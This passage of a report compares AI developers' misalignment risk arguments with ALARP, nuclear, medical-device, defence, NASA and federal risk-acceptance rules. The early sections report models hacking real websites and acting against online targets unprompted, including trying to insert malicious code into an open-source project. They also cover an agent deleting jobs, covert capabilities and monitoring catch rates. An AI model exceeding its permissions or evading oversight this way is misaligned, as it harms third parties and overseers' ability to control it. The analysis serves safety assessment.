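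| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Anthropic's search for routes to catastrophe, which produced eight |
| 8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | It would be hard to do unnoticed, and few people would want the result |

Most of this depends on the first claim. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities, because it could no longer treat a lack of visible misbehaviour as good evidence. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so. He points out that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. Anthropic also disclosed that its training had put a good deal of grading pressure on models' written reasoning. That pressure could teach a model to write what graders like, which would make its reasoning less useful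 as evidence.

The third claim combines four lines of evidence. According to the headings in Anthropic's report, two suggest that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely". This conclusion is reasonable if the four are fairly independent, but experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment both depend on Anthropic's ability to notice misalignment. If that ability is weaker than the company thinks, both are weaker evidence.

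For the fifth claim, the arithmetic of repeated attempts from section 1 works in the developer's favour. Suppose monitoring catches 20% of a misaligned model's harmful actions. If the model needs 20 independent actions to cause a catastrophe, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If one action is enough, the chance is only 20%. The actions may also not be independent, because a gap in monitoring that hides one could hide all 20. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misaligned behaviour, so staff might not recognise a warning sign when they see one.

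Mowshowitz also noticed that the eighth claim rates one part of the risk as "low". The total risk can't be lower than any of its parts, so the argument could not have supported an overall rating of "very low".

### Why did the rating rise?

Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" risk, The Next Web reported. Anthropic chose "low" instead because recent cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain.

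The most important incident occurred when the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and other models with their normal safeguards removed and with internet access deliberately provided. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the institute ran one challenge 122 times in late July, and in ten of those runs a model acted against real targets online without being told to. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its rating.

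In other cases, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during the company's own evaluations and hacked real websites three times. Mowshowitz stresses that Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI later prompted it to review its records. These incidents are a problem for the argument because the models didn't need strong covert capabilities to escape notice when nobody was checking those records.

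Mowshowitz would be inclined to call the risk "medium". He had expected stronger arguments, so reading Anthropic's made him slightly less confident that the risk was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but not independently check the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

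### Accepting the risk of internal use

Anthropic now reviews a model before its own staff begin using it widely. This review is much shorter than the one for a Risk Report and consists mostly of discussions among the people responsible. Most or all of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model, because the final version has only just finished training. For Model 2, Anthropic started with a limited internal deployment in places with better controls.

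Mowshowitz welcomes the review but suggests that it may come too late. If internal use is the most dangerous stage, the main assessment should come before it. But careful internal use also produces some of the best evidence about how a model behaves, so a company that waited for all the evidence could never begin using the model. A company could mostly avoid this problem by starting with a small deployment under strict controls and doing a full review before wider use, though this would slow it down.

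Internal use can be hard to judge even afterwards, as one incident at Anthropic shows. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither the logs nor the automated monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but can't confirm this without a record. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, but monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses AI on sensitive clusters.

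Google DeepMind's rules cover internal use of its models. In April 2026 it introduced a tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level if it can find and use details about where it is running, and can get around basic oversight, well enough that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. The company will then periodically assess the residual risk, including from high-risk internal deployments. These assessments cover the model's tendencies, its abilities and the defences against it. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google DeepMind says it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

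This is a sensible trigger, because the company doesn't have to show that a model is misaligned before it acts. But the requirements that follow are weaker, since the rule sets no interval between assessments and doesn't require a safety case at this level.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company argue that a model won't cause severe harm on its own initiative because it lacks the autonomy to do so, because it is reliably aligned, or because oversight would catch and stop it. The argument from limited autonomy is the simplest because it holds even if the model's intentions are bad, but it stops working as models improve. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was relying on alignment tests and monitoring.

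### A safety case that depended on its definitions

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that used an argument from inability. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It reasoned that a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans to cause such harm. Tests showed that Gemini lacked at least one of these, so Google DeepMind concluded that it could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.

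Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) tested this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, using methods from other safety-critical industries. Six people spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They praised Google DeepMind for explaining its reasoning unusually clearly and publishing its evaluations, but found that its conclusion depended on terms it had left undefined.

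The most important term the case left undefined was "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. With that definition, they could challenge the claim that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. This happened without anyone acting covertly, so a model with the same access might not need stealth to cause severe harm.

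Their other main example is weaker. In 2012, a faulty software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, less than half the reviewers' own threshold. Google DeepMind could also answer that it meant something much worse than a computer outage, such as a permanent loss of human control. Its argument is more convincing under that definition, but it then leaves open whether Gemini could cause a $2 billion accident.

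The case also left unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Search, Android and Chrome. A model that is safe enough to help with experiments in one laboratory may not be safe enough to change software that billions of people use.

The test results also gave the safety case less support than it needed. Barrett and colleagues judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on these stealth tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked dangerous stealth abilities in real use. The results for situational awareness had the same weakness. Understanding its surroundings also makes a model more useful, so Google DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities that the safety case relied on Gemini lacking.

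Google DeepMind listed several possible flaws in its argument and maintained that the argument would hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed it, took this to mean that the company had accepted the flaws as residual risks. They concluded that nobody could properly accept these risks, because Google DeepMind had not estimated how large they were or explained why they were acceptable. That is a demanding standard for a document that may have been only a research exercise, and the reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on a deployment.

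### Can "very low" be an acceptance standard?

"Very low" describes the risk, but it does not appear to work as a standard, which would mark a point at which Anthropic acts differently. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 while stating that it now considered the risk of catastrophic harm "low rather than very low". Its policy doesn't attach any limit on release or internal use to either label.

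The labels are also hard to check. On 25 June Anthropic corrected the summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing the alignment risk rating from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. The original "low" was probably an editing mistake, but a reader could not have worked out from the evidence which label was right, because neither was defined. In August Anthropic also rated the risk from novel biological weapons "low", although the top of its estimated range for the overall danger, given in section 7, was 400 times the bottom.

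Outsiders can still hold a company to a rating that has no number, to some extent, by showing that its argument is too weak to support the rating. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Publishing a probability of catastrophe would not necessarily be better. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe through misalignment, so the estimate would be mostly guesswork, as it would be for misuse. Anthropic could instead say in advance which findings would change its decision. Mowshowitz asks for this in his comments on one of the eight routes to catastrophe, where Anthropic wrote that it would invest in stronger defences "if required" but did not say when they would be required.

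The claim about covert capabilities would be a good place to start, since so much else depends on it. Anthropic already tests how well its models can reason without writing their reasoning down. It could publish the score at which it would stop relying on the claim, and commit to restricting internal use of any model that reached that score until it had a new argument. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October report on unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, and the company could set a similar limit on the number of serious unintended actions it would tolerate. Outsiders could tell when Anthropic had crossed either limit, though neither would show how likely a catastrophe is.

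## How do ALARP and numerical limits work in other industries?

Regulators of mines, chemical plants and nuclear power stations have used written standards for residual risk for decades. Britain's main standard is ALARP, which requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares the risk from reactors with numerical goals. Under the international standard for medical devices, manufacturers weigh residual risk against the benefit to patients.

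### From a coal mine to a general duty

The test for what is "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after the side of an underground road collapsed and killed a miner. According to a summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr (*Edwards v National Coal Board*, 2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to keep the roof and sides of every underground road secure. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless it could prove that securing the road was not reasonably practicable. The Coal Board argued that shoring up all its roads would cost too much, but it lost because only some of them needed shoring up.

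Lord Justice Asquith said the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner had a defence only if the sacrifice was in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 placed a similar duty on employers generally. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces much of the Act, explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* how this differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which an organisation adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, an employer must adopt the measure unless it can show that the costs are grossly higher than the benefits, so it must also act when the evidence is unclear.

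The courts have never said how far costs must exceed benefits to be "grossly" disproportionate. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* reports that a former head of HSE suggested figures at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For risks to workers, costs up to three times the benefits would not be grossly disproportionate. For risks to the public, the factor would be about two for low risks and ten for high ones. HSE gives these as rules of thumb and has no formula for every case.

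### Good practice comes first

Most decisions need no calculation, because HSE expects employers to start with established good practice. If good practice is to put a guard on a dangerous machine, the employer must fit one, even if people use the machine for only a few minutes a day. Employers can use a different method if they show that it works at least as well.

HSE distinguishes good practice from best practice, and tells its inspectors not to enforce a stricter standard just because a few employers have adopted it. It also accepts weaker controls if sound evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than people thought.

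For new technology, there may be no relevant good practice. The operator then has to work out what more it could do to reduce the risk, and justify anything it decides not to do. ONR expects operators to start with the safest option and consider partial measures if the full measure is not reasonable. The operator's ability to pay does not affect the standard it has to meet.

The duty continues after the plant opens. ONR expects operators to compare old plants with modern standards, though it accepts that some upgrades are not worth making. It may agree that a plant is too close to retirement to justify an improvement, but only if the closing date is irrevocable and typically within ten years.

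### Three regions of risk

ALARP alone sets no upper limit on risk. If every further precaution were extremely expensive, an operator could meet the duty while exposing people to a very high risk. HSE therefore combines ALARP with limits on how much risk it will tolerate. It developed these limits for nuclear power in 1988 and extended them to other industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

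| Region | One person's annual risk of death | HSE's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between these limits and 1 in a million | Allows the activity if the operator keeps the risk ALARP and reviews it periodically |
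| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Does not usually press for more, though the operator must still take reasonably practicable measures |

HSE calls a risk "tolerable" if society as a whole is willing to live with it to secure some benefit, in the confidence that someone is controlling it properly. This is different from "acceptable", and individuals may still object to having the risk imposed on them. The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the one for workers.

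The upper limits rarely affect a decision, because most industries are much safer than the limits require. In 1999/2000, the annual death rate was about 1 in 14,600 in British mining and quarrying and about 1 in 389,000 in services. The limits are also guidelines, and HSE allows exceptions, such as for emergency crews who briefly face very high risks to save lives.

A low average risk can also hide a serious problem. In the late 1990s, the public's annual risk of dying in a gas incident was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were avoiding cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants.

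ONR treats the limits and ALARP as separate tests. The operator of an old plant may have done everything reasonably practicable and still expose workers to an unacceptable risk. A risk of one in two million may not be ALARP if the operator has ignored a cheap fix.

### Accidents that kill many people

Limits on individual risk are a poor guide to how many people could die in a single accident. A chemical plant might expose each of its neighbours to only a small risk, but one explosion could kill hundreds of them. HSE therefore also has a criterion for a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical site or a pipeline. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if such an accident's estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

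That figure came from a political judgement about the industrial installations around Canvey Island, on the Thames. HSE had studied the installations, and Parliament discussed the results. Ministers considered the risk that remained after improvements to be just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, covered major chemical hazards. It extended the criterion to other death tolls by assuming that the tolerable frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. The limit would then be 1 in 50,000 a year for an accident killing 500 or more people, and 1 in 500,000 a year for one killing 5,000 or more.

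The limit applies to each activity separately, so the national risk depends on how many activities there are. If Britain had 100 sites exactly at the limit, an accident killing at least 50 people would happen about once every 50 years on average.

HSE is stricter when it advises on new housing near chemical plants, because building the houses somewhere else is much cheaper than making an existing plant safer. It generally advises against a significant development if a resident's annual risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of the upper limit for the public.

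### How much should a chemical plant spend to prevent an explosion?

HSE's checklist for cost-benefit analysis gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion could kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will operate for 25 years, so the chance of an explosion during its lifetime is about 1 in 4,000.

To find the benefit of eliminating the risk, HSE multiplies the number of people harmed by a value for preventing each injury or death, then by the chance of an explosion over 25 years.

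| Harm | People | Value of preventing each case | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

HSE considers a disproportion factor above ten unlikely, so spending up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk might be reasonably practicable. The company would have to justify using a smaller factor. The calculation leaves out property damage and doesn't discount future benefits.

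The result depends heavily on the estimated frequency of explosions. If the true frequency were 1 in 10,000 a year, the company might have to spend up to £930,000. HSE therefore recommends varying the uncertain inputs to see whether the conclusion changes (a sensitivity analysis).

In *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE calls it "obviously proportionate" to spend £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people. That would be true if the explosion were likely, but not necessarily if it were rare. If it had the same 1 in 4,000 chance of happening over the plant's lifetime as in the previous example, the benefit of preventing the deaths would be about £50,000, using the same value for each life. Even a factor of ten would then justify spending only about £500,000.

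### When does the next precaution stop being worthwhile?

A company usually has several possible measures to compare. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the British pipeline operators' association, gives worked examples with fictional costs. It values preventing a death at £2.5 million and generally recommends a disproportion factor of ten. The benefits in this table follow from its figures.

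| Pipeline and measure | Annual cost | Annual safety benefit | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban: more frequent patrols | £2,700 | £660 | 4.1 |
| Suburban: protective slabs | £3,125 | £910 | 3.4 |
| Rural: protective slabs | £9,375 | £925 | 10.1 |
| Rural: thicker pipe | £25,000 | £1,003 | 24.9 |

Both suburban measures cost more than their estimated benefit, but not grossly more, so the existing pipeline is not ALARP. The operator has to consider adopting one or both. The cost of the thicker rural pipe is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

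The rural slabs are borderline, and UKOPA tells the operator to check that its assumptions are cautious before rejecting this measure. If the slabs cost £1,200 a metre instead of £1,250, the ratio would fall from 10.1 to 9.7, which is enough to change the answer.

The order in which the operator considers the measures also matters, because a measure can look much more reasonable compared with doing nothing than compared with the next best precaution. Once the operator had laid the slabs, the thicker pipe would add only about £79 a year in safety benefit. It would add about £15,600 in cost if the operator had to pay the full difference between the two options, making the ratio of extra cost to extra benefit nearly 200.

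### Numerical goals for American reactors

The NRC adopted its safety goals in a 1986 policy statement. It wanted nuclear power to add no significant risk to the life and health of people living nearby. It also wanted the risk to society to be comparable to or below that of other viable ways of generating electricity. It then turned these aims into two numerical objectives:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
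- For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

At the death rates of the time, these came to roughly 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year, close to HSE's broadly acceptable level.

Calculating deaths near a reactor requires assumptions about the weather, evacuation and the effects of radiation, so the NRC also uses simpler measures. Two of these are frequencies per reactor per year: 1 in 10,000 for core damage, and 1 in 100,000 for a large release of radiation before people nearby can evacuate. If 100 reactors each exactly met the first figure, core damage would occur at one of them about once a century on average.

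Meeting the goals is not enough for a reactor's owner to get permission to operate. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) gives the NRC's legal standard as "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", which the NRC has traditionally applied through detailed rules on design, siting and operation. The goals help the NRC judge whether those rules are strict enough. ALARP is different because the operator's duty to reduce risk doesn't end at a numerical target. HSE's limits only mark where a risk becomes unacceptable or where regulators usually stop pressing for further reductions.

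The two objectives are easy to compare with ordinary dangers, but they count only deaths. An accident that killed few people but left a town uninhabitable for decades could barely count toward either.

The NRC has also long required licensees to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a rule resembling ALARP. On 1 July 2026, it proposed replacing this rule with a graded approach, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said it was not "lowering the standard for safety".

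### Weighing risk against benefit in medical devices

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, sets no maximum level of risk. Its 2019 edition instead requires each manufacturer to write down its criteria for acceptable risk in advance, in a risk management plan. The criteria must cover harms whose probability the manufacturer can't estimate, and the plan must state how the manufacturer will judge the overall residual risk.

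The manufacturer then identifies hazards, estimates the risks and reduces them in a fixed order of preference. It first tries to make the design inherently safe, then adds protective measures such as alarms, and finally relies on warnings and training. It also has to check whether each measure creates new hazards. For example, nurses may learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often.

If one risk still fails the criteria and the manufacturer can't practicably reduce it further, the manufacturer may examine whether the medical benefits outweigh it. After assessing each risk separately, the manufacturer must weigh all the residual risks together against the benefits of the device's intended use, because several acceptable risks could add up to an unacceptable one. If the overall risk is unacceptable, the manufacturer can add controls, change the device or restrict its use.

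Suppose, with invented figures, that an implant causes one death a year among every 1,000 patients. If it prevents 50 deaths from heart failure in the same group, doctors and patients may accept the risk. If it only improves a patient's appearance, the same risk would probably be unacceptable. HSE's upper limit for the public, one in 10,000 a year, would rule out both devices, but that limit is for people who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit. A heart patient benefits personally and can usually consent to the risk.

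Writing the criteria first makes it harder for a manufacturer to choose ones that its finished device happens to meet. But the manufacturer still writes them, so it could set lenient criteria and comply with the process. The standard therefore works best when a regulator or another independent body examines the criteria as well as the test results. The manufacturer must also keep collecting information after the device goes on sale, and revisit its judgement if the risks turn out to be larger or the benefits smaller than expected.

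### Does ALARP put a price on life?

HSE says that the value placed on preventing a death, such as £1 million or £2.5 million, reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay about £10 to reduce their annual risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay about £1 million to prevent one expected death. Many people object to such calculations, and HSE replies that the figure is not the value of anyone's life.

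This explains the number but only partly answers the objection. How much people will pay depends partly on what they can afford, and those who face the risk may not receive the benefits. The upper limits and the bias towards safety give people some protection that a simple comparison of costs and benefits would not. But somebody still has to choose the value. If UKOPA tripled its figure to £7.5 million, the ratio for the thicker rural pipe would fall from 24.9 to 8.3, and the operator could no longer use a factor of ten to reject the pipe.

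### Does it work for rare catastrophes?

A calculation based on average deaths per year treats an accident that kills 1,000 people once every million years the same as one that kills a single person every 1,000 years. Most societies would react very differently to the two. The estimated frequency of the larger accident is also much less reliable, because no plant has operated for anything close to a million years.

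HSE's criterion for accidents with 50 or more deaths partly addresses this, and so does allowing a higher disproportion factor when the consequences are severe. HSE also expects high-hazard sites to consider events they could normally ignore as too unlikely, such as a severe earthquake, and says a lack of certainty doesn't justify failing to take precautions. But extending its criterion in proportion to the death toll doesn't require extra caution for the largest accidents. The withdrawn chemical guidance moved towards using expected deaths after researchers questioned whether to give large accidents extra weight in the calculation.

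These replies are strongest when engineers can estimate how often an event will happen from equipment failures and past accidents. For an event with no close precedent, a precise cost-benefit ratio may mainly reflect the analyst's assumptions. HSE and ONR say a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the sole argument that a risk is ALARP.

### Can companies exaggerate the cost?

The company that would pay for a precaution usually estimates its cost, so it has a reason to overstate that cost. It can also understate the benefit by choosing optimistic accident rates. In the example of the rural slabs, a 4% change in one price is enough to alter the conclusion.

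Regulators limit which costs companies can count when deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. HSE excludes the extra cost of a "deluxe" measure if a standard one would work as well, and makes companies subtract savings, such as reduced damage to property, from the cost of the measure. ONR allows a nuclear operator to count lost profit if it has to stop a reactor to install a safety measure. If the reactor was going to stop anyway, the operator can count only the profit lost during the additional delay.

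A company also can't use cost-benefit analysis to justify falling short of established good practice. This rule is probably the strongest protection, because inspectors can check whether a guard or valve is present much more easily than they can challenge a confidential estimate of lost profit. The rule is weakest for new technology, where there may be little good practice and only the company may know the real costs.

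### Is gross disproportion too strict?

Some critics think ALARP makes people too cautious. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which reviewed British nuclear regulation for the government, said in its interim report that the current interpretation encouraged risk aversion and added cost and delay. The government, regulators and industry responded to similar concerns in the UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025). *Ways of Working* says that ALARP does not mean eliminating risk at any cost. They agreed that evidence should be proportionate to the danger and that people need to recognise when "enough evidence is enough".

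The gross disproportion test also faces a legal objection. SHP, a health and safety magazine, points out that *Edwards* was a personal injury claim, not a criminal case, and came before the 1974 Act. In *Baker v Quantum*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about factory workers' hearing loss, a judge called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". HSE and ONR still use it.

In its final report in November 2025, the taskforce recommended replacing the test. The law firm Burges Salmon says the taskforce wanted a test based on what is proportionate, considering several aspects of the level of risk. According to *Fingleton Review Comment* (2025), from the think tank Policy Exchange, the Prime Minister accepted all the recommendations and promised legislation.

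If "proportionate" meant that a precaution's cost must not exceed its estimated benefit, operators could reject all four of UKOPA's pipeline measures, including the suburban patrols and slabs that the current test favours. Supporters could reasonably say that the money would save more lives elsewhere. But the company would keep the savings unless somebody required it to spend them on safety, and the people living beside the pipeline would still bear the risk.

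## Who may accept risk in defence, spaceflight and government computing?

The US military, NASA and US federal agencies each have their own rules for which official may accept the risk that remains, which a numerical limit on risk doesn't settle. All three sets of rules require a particular official to accept a known risk before the system goes into use. The military and NASA also require agreement from people outside the programme for the more serious safety risks.

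### Defence: the level of risk determines who signs

American weapons programmes rate safety hazards under the military standard MIL-STD-882E, whose current version is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Engineers judge how severe an accident could be and how likely it is over the life of one item, such as a truck or an aircraft. An accident that could kill even one person is rated "catastrophic", the top severity category.

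| Chance over one item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: at least 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

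The probabilities are examples that a programme can adapt. The Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), sets out who can accept each level of risk. A programme manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks must be accepted by someone at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks by the acquisition executive, who is in charge of buying for a whole service. The lead engineer must document the acceptance before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard, so the rule covers tests as well as finished weapons.

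A user representative must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The representative must be of equivalent rank to the person accepting the risk, which makes it harder for a senior official to pressure a junior officer into agreeing.

In November 2025, the Pentagon announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive officers (Lopez, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, 2026). The Air Force made the change on 4 July 2026 (AFACPO, *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*, 2026). One aim of the reform is to get weapons to troops as quickly as possible. An official who is accountable for speed has a reason to accept a serious risk, so the users' concurrence becomes more important.

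Suppose, with invented figures, that the Army is developing a truck whose battery could catch fire and kill the crew. Engineers estimate a 1 in 200 chance of this over the life of each truck. The severity is catastrophic and the probability is occasional, so the risk is rated high and only the acquisition executive can accept it. The programme then puts fire barriers between the battery cells and adds an automatic extinguisher, which lowers the estimate to 1 in 20,000. A fire could still kill the crew, so the severity is still catastrophic, but the probability is now remote and the risk is rated serious. An official one level down can accept it if the users' representative agrees. In a fleet of 5,000 trucks, the expected number of fatal fires has fallen from 25 to 0.25.

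If the engineers also moved the battery so that a fire could disable someone but not kill them, the severity would fall to critical and the risk to medium. The programme manager could then accept the risk without the users' agreement.

These bands are very wide. A chance of 1 in 1,100 per truck would mean four or five fatal fires across the fleet, and a chance of 1 in 900,000 would probably mean none, but both are classed as serious. Small changes in an estimate can also matter too much. Moving from 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,100 takes the decision away from the acquisition executive. The lead engineer who assesses the risk works for the programme manager. *Adaptive Acquisition Framework Pathways*, from the Pentagon's acquisition university (DAU), says the manager also decides which safety risks the programme must reduce and which it can accept, in consultation with the users' representative. Some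 hazards need outside safety reviews, which partly offsets the manager's influence.

Software doesn't fit the table well, because engineers can't estimate its failure rate from experience with worn parts. Instead, the amount of analysis and testing a programme must do depends on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. If software acting autonomously could cause a death, the programme must either finish this work or ask a more senior official to accept a high risk.

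The same rules apply when someone finds a new hazard in a system already in use. Forbes (2015) explained in an Air Force briefing that the service must get the risk accepted immediately or ground the system. If the acquisition executive and the users' representative can't agree to accept a high risk, nobody should use the system.

### NASA: the crew has to consent

NASA lists its main rules on risk, NPR 8000.4C, as valid until April 2027. Under these and its wider governance rules, independent technical authorities must agree that a risk to human safety is acceptable, and the people who will take the risk and their supervisors must consent to it. The programme manager then formally accepts the risk.

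NASA's technical authorities cover engineering, safety and health. They have their own funding and chain of command, so a programme manager can't cut the budget of someone who objects. The manager also can't simply note an objection and carry on, but a refusal isn't final, because the two sides can take the disagreement to more senior officials and eventually to NASA's Administrator.

Consent gives astronauts more power than most soldiers have. In defence, the users' representative speaks for the people exposed to a hazard, but a truck driver can't refuse to drive the truck. Consent means little if the crew doesn't know about a problem, and people living under a rocket's path can't give it. For them, NASA limits the number of casualties it expects from a launch.

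### Federal computing: an official who can't pass the decision on

US federal agencies follow the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), published by NIST, the US standards agency, when they decide whether a computer system is secure enough to use. An agency must assign a senior official, called the "authorizing official", to authorise the system before it starts operating. CSF Tools' reference page on this requirement, *CA-6*, shows that it applies even to systems where a breach would do little damage.

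Only the authorizing official can accept the risk. A designated representative can do much of the preparatory work but cannot make or sign the decision. The official consults a senior risk officer first but doesn't need that officer's agreement. Authorizing officials often control the system's budget or run the operations that depend on it, so they are less independent than NASA's technical authorities. Most of the independence has to come from the assessors who test the system. If staff fix a weakness, the assessors add the new result but leave the original finding in the report.

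An authorisation has conditions and usually an end date. Suppose an agency wants to launch a payments website before it has finished setting up two-step login for its staff. The official might authorise the site for six months, provided that staff log in only from the agency's own offices. The authorisation then expires and the official has to decide again. An agency can drop the end date if its monitoring is good enough, but the official must still review at set intervals whether the risk remains acceptable.

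Officials also report their decisions to others in the agency, who can consider the combined risks. This could reveal a problem that no single authorisation shows, such as 20 systems that all depend on the same weak password service.

### Why do these systems use signatures and expiry dates?

Requiring more senior approval for larger risks makes it harder for a manager with a deadline to accept them quietly. A signature gives investigators a starting point if something goes wrong, and it may make the person signing more careful. Technical experts who don't work for the programme can object without risking its budget or their own jobs. Expiry dates and reviews help catch reasonable decisions that have become bad ones as systems, threats and evidence have changed.

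None of this guarantees a good decision. NASA had formal reviews, written waivers and a safety organisation before it lost two space shuttles.

### Challenger: six waivers in a row

On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of Challenger's solid rocket boosters. The shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, and NASA had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged them.

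After a flight in 1985, engineers found erosion on a backup O-ring in a booster's nozzle joint, which meant that the primary seal had failed. NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolved or waived the problem. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, had imposed the constraint and then regularly waived it. Six consecutive waivers preceded Challenger's last flight. The senior officials who reviewed that flight knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

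The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against flying in the forecast cold weather. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The Presidential Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had first failed to recognise the fault in the joint, then failed to fix it and "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk". It also found that NASA's safety programme, which had several overlapping offices during the Moon landings, had become ineffective by 1986, although NASA still had safety staff.

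In passages quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers' decisions seemed normal to people inside NASA. She disagreed that the managers had recklessly broken the rules. Engineers' analysis of the damage and the safe return of later flights had convinced them that it was safe to fly. She called this gradual change the "normalization of deviance".

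If Vaughan is right, requiring approval from one more person who shared the same beliefs might have changed nothing. But the commission's finding about the waivers still matters, because senior officials never had the chance to ask why the same problem needed a sixth waiver. A rule that sent each repeated waiver to a higher level would have given them that chance.

The successful flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Before Challenger's last launch, shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still be 38%. The flights could therefore rule out a very dangerous shuttle, but not one that would probably lose a crew within a few years.

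### Columbia: a defect becomes routine maintenance

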